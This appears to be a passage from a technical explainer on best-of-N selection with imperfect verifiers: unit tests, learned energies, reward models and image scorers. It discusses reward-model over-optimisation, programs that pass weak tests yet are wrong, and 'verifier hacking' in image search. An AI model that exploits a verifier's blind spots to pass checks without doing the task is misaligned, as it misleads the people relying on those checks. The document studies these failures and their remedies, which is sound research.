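A user could add a second verifier with the same error rates and keep only the answers that both accept. If the two verifiers' mistakes were independent, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from 32% to 81%. If the second verifier accepted half of the wrong answers that got past the first, the share would rise only to 46%.

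### Three verifiers with the same AUROC

A graded energy has no such fixed ceiling, because it can still distinguish among the accepted answers. Its result depends on which answers have the most extreme energies. The table compares the yes/no verifier with two graded energies, again with 5% of candidates right. For both graded energies, right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. The two distributions are equally wide in one case, and the wrong answers' distribution is twice as wide in the other. All three verifiers have an AUROC of 0.90.

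| Verifier | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| Graded, equal spread | 27% | 69% | 93% |
| Graded, wrong answers spread twice as widely | 21% | 18% | 4.5% |
| Oracle | 40% | 99% | 100% |

The three energy functions are hard to tell apart with ten candidates, but with 1,000, one is nearly perfect and another is slightly worse than picking at random. When the energies of right and wrong answers are equally spread out, an answer with very low energy is almost always right, but when the energies of wrong answers are more spread out, a few wrong answers have the lowest energies. These few answers hardly affect AUROC because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers.

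Agreement has survived heavier search with some verifiers but not with others. On mazes, success kept rising with larger pools of candidate solutions when VFScale's energy was used to select among them, but slipped when an outside classifier was used.

### Programs that pass the tests

Unit tests are a yes/no verifier that programmers use in practice. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and accepted those that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. They used HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests for the same tasks, as the ground truth. Some accepted programs failed these tests, for example because they mishandled an empty list or silently turned decimals into whole numbers.

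Weaker models wrote more of these false successes. Several wrote so many that their accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. No number of extra samples could close that gap, because sampling more doesn't change the share of accepted programs that are correct on a given task.

Across many tasks, the share of accepted programs that are right falls as the number of attempts grows. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 50% of programs right, and half are hard, with 1% right, and the tests accept 90% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones. After one attempt per task, 75% of the accepted programs are right. If sampling continues until a program passes on every task, only 49% are right, because every hard task now has an accepted program, and 92% of those are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after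 three attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The decline was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, and they found no explanation for the difference. The remedy here is to limit the search, but the right limit depends on the penalty for a mistake, and if there is none, further attempts never hurt.

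### Rating every possible answer

A search may return a wrong answer because it missed the right one, even though the right one had the lowest energy. Searching more can fix this. But if a wrong answer has the lowest energy, searching more only makes that answer more likely to come up. Computing the energy of every possible answer shows which case applies, and is feasible for small problems.

Stambler (2026), in *P(Yes)*, did this with logic puzzles, half of them about seating guests and half 4×4 grids in which no symbol repeats in a row or column. A language model sees the clues and one complete answer, and the prompt asks whether every part is correct. The energy is

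$$E(y)=-\log p(\text{Yes}),$$

with the probability taken over "Yes" and "No" alone. The model never writes a solution or any reasoning.

In one puzzle with four guests, the starting answer put two of them in the same seat and had a "Yes" probability of 0.14 (energy 1.97). The solution had a probability of 0.80 (energy 0.22). Reaching the solution required moving two guests, and moving either one alone still left a conflict, so a search that changes one guest at a time could easily stall. Stambler's method measures how the energy responds to single changes and to pairs of changes, then adds these effects into a rough model of the energy landscape. It uses that model to find a promising joint change, which it checks with the real energy.

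With Qwen3.8-27B, this search followed by random one- and two-part changes raised the number of fully solved puzzles from 2 to 30 out of 128. The share of blanks filled correctly rose from 27.8% to 48.5%. The full procedure rated about 217 answers per puzzle.

Of the 128 puzzles, 51 had few enough possible answers (at most 2,048) to rate them all. The lowest-energy answer was correct for 21 of these and the starting answer for 2, so better search could gain up to 19 puzzles. On the other 30, the verifier gave a wrong answer the lowest energy, so even a perfect search would have returned a wrong answer.

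Agreement that looks excellent on pairs can fail under exhaustive search, so 21 out of 51 is a better result than it sounds. A puzzle with four guests and four seats has 256 possible answers, and the right one has to beat all 255 others. If each wrong answer had the same independent chance of beating it, a success rate of 41% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.997.

Stambler also tested 68 short forms with several linked questions, all small enough to rate every possible answer. The lowest-energy answer was right on 33 forms, while the incomplete search found the right answer on 34. On at least one form, the search apparently did better because it missed a wrong answer with lower energy.

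Lowering the energy can also add errors to the answers that remain wrong. On 47 puzzles, searching by random edits raised the number solved for each of five models but lowered the share of correct blanks. For StartLux Instant, one of the five, solved puzzles rose from 10 to about 18 while correct blanks fell from 75.7% to 65.0%. The joint search raised both, to 35 puzzles and 88.7%. Stambler notes that where exact rules are available, as they are for these puzzles, a checker that uses only the rules is an essential comparison and may make the learned energy unnecessary.

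### How reward models fail in the tail

The classic measurements of over-optimisation, where choosing harder by a verifier makes the results worse, come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth. Its preferences between pairs of responses provided the training data for smaller reward models, which then acted as verifiers. As N grew, the true reward of the chosen response first rose and then fell, following

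$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log N-\tfrac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the verifier. The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen responses and ordinary samples. The true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$.

This formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, still held when tested up to N = 60,000. That increase in N raises $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2, so best-of-N approaches and passes its peak slowly. Verifiers with more parameters or more training data did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

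Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the rating is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then on average a fixed fraction of any apparent gain is real:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{reward})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

When the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half as much as the rating. The true reward can fall as the rating rises only if errors are larger or more common at the extremes, as they are for the energy whose wrong answers spread more widely.

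Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach with a ground-truth model of 70 billion parameters and verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law also includes the amount of preference data and accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. In both studies the ground truth is a reward model, so the curves may differ for human judgements.

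### Putting a limit on selection

Best-of-N sampling can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of N, so the mean squared error of the ratings among chosen outputs can be at most N times that among ordinary samples. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon=0.02$ on ordinary samples, the error among chosen outputs could reach 0.2 with 100 samples and 1, the full width of the scale, with 2,500.

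Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal method. Up to a constant factor, and for large enough N, the shortfall is at most

$$R_{\max}\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $C$ measures how rarely the generator produces what the ideal method would return. If a share $q$ of outputs are correct and the ideal method always returns a correct one, $C=1/q$. As $N$ grows, the left-hand term shrinks because a good candidate is more likely to turn up, while the right-hand term grows because the verifier's errors matter more. The paper proves that some verifiers behave almost as badly as the right-hand term allows. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every verifier gets worse with more samples.

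Their remedy replaces picking the top candidate with a gentler preference for high ratings. If $\hat r(y)$ is the rating, the method returns $y$ with its ordinary probability multiplied by

$$w(y)=\max\left(0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the weights average one. With ratings from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, no output can become more than 11 times as likely. A falsely top-rated output that makes up one in 1,000 samples then comes back about 1% of the time at most, however many samples a user draws, whereas best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time. The price is that a rare right answer gets no more than the same 11-fold boost.

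Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, limited | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, limited | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
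| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Only the smallest reward model gave worse answers than no selection, and the limited method prevented most of that loss. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, and the figures use the best setting of $\beta$. Changing the verifier mattered much more than changing the selection method.

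### When more samples help the verifier

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found a case where verification improved with larger pools. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers per question and check each one many times in natural language. Each answer's rating was the share of its checks that judged it correct, and direct comparisons between answers settled near-ties. The method solved 8 of 15 problems from the 2024 AIME, compared with 4 for majority vote, and 97 of 140 reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 75 for majority vote. Each result comes from one run.

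On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 answers was right, and 124 gave the same wrong answer. The right answer was rated 0.98, the most common wrong answer 0.36, and the highest-rated wrong answer 0.76.

They also looked only at questions for which the pool contained a right answer, leaving out easy questions. The verifier's success on these rose with the number of samples, even though larger pools give it more chances to rate a wrong answer highest. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to include a right answer with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to recognise. The graded energy with equal spread also improves with more candidates. When its pool contains a right answer, it finds one 66% of the time with 10 candidates and 93% with 1,000. These results are consistent with a verifier whose highest ratings are reliable, at least up to 200 samples.

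### Verifier hacking in image generators

Ma and colleagues use the term "verifier hacking" for search that satisfies a verifier's biases instead of improving the images. When they chose images of a given class by how confidently a classifier recognised them, the images became easier to recognise but less varied. The classifier rates one image at a time, so it cannot measure variety.

They then searched for images matching 200 varied prompts, using about as much computation per prompt as generating 96 images. The table shows how four measures rated the chosen images. The grade, out of 100, comes from a separate multimodal language model.

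| Chosen by | Visual appeal | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Visual appeal | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Choosing images by either visual appeal or prompt match slightly lowered the other. The losses were small because every image still came from the unchanged generator. Choosing by the average of each image's rank under the three verifiers gave the best grade. But on a benchmark that tests only whether images match their prompts, ImageReward alone beat the combination in all six categories, because the combination also counted visual appeal, which that benchmark doesn't measure.

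The other remedy they tried was local search, which makes small changes to one starting noise pattern instead of drawing new ones. It preserved more variety in the class images, but on the 200 prompts it got lower grades than unrestricted search with every verifier (87.3 against 88.2 for the combination). Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, found that unrestricted search also did better with a budget of only 12 images. The distance between generated and real infrared images, where lower is better, fell from 74.6 without search to 69.2 with local search and 66.7 with unrestricted search. Restricting the search made these scores worse, and at small budgets there may be little hacking to prevent.

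A better verifier can make search more effective. *Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks a prompt into questions, such as whether there are exactly four bananas, and rates an image by the lowest of the answers' probabilities. On finished images for counting prompts, this method rated the correct image above the incorrect one in 93% of pairs, compared with 72% for ImageReward. On blurry previews a fifth of the way through denoising, the figures were 86% and 52%. A search that discards candidates early has to rely on such previews, which ordinary verifiers never saw in training. Early discarding with *Keystone*'s ratings beat best-of-8 with every other verifier, while using less than half as much generator computation. The method rates position using GenEval's own geometric rule, so the 97% result in that category probably overstates its accuracy, but this doesn't affect the counting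 results.

### Does a good benchmark score predict good choices?

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model ranks correctly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy predicts results when a reward model is used. They trained ten reward models on the same preferences, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. They measured success as the true reward gained by using the imperfect model, divided by the gain from using the ground truth. For best-of-N, this ratio is the share of gap closed.

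Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs, correlated more strongly with success in best-of-N (Kendall's tau of 0.66) than with success in reinforcement learning (0.47). Models with similar accuracy could still perform very differently in use. The correlation also varied with the kind of question. Accuracy on mathematics had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N success on mathematics, but accuracy on code had only 0.24.

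Testing on responses from the model that would generate the candidates did not consistently improve the prediction. This seems to conflict with the advice to test a verifier on the user's own generator, but the errors in this experiment came from randomly flipped labels, so they probably had little to do with which model wrote a response. The errors of verifiers that learn misleading signs of quality could depend much more on the source. Including more responses per prompt did improve the prediction, even when the total number of responses or labels stayed fixed.

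Most prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. One group of questions has several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. Models that led the original RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2*, and scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-N results. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-N gains in mathematics and programming.

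Even a test with four responses per prompt gives little information about the extremes. The three verifiers with an AUROC of 0.90 would get fairly similar scores on such a test but very different results with 1,000 candidates. A user who plans to draw 1,000 candidates needs labelled pools of about that size, and can then plot accuracy against the number of candidates, N, and choose the N where accuracy peaks.

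Benchmark scores are less predictive of results after reinforcement learning, which changes the generator during training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that a reward model rates only the current generator's outputs during training, so its accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading. Malik and colleagues found that results could drop sharply when the reward model and the generator came from different model families, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score.
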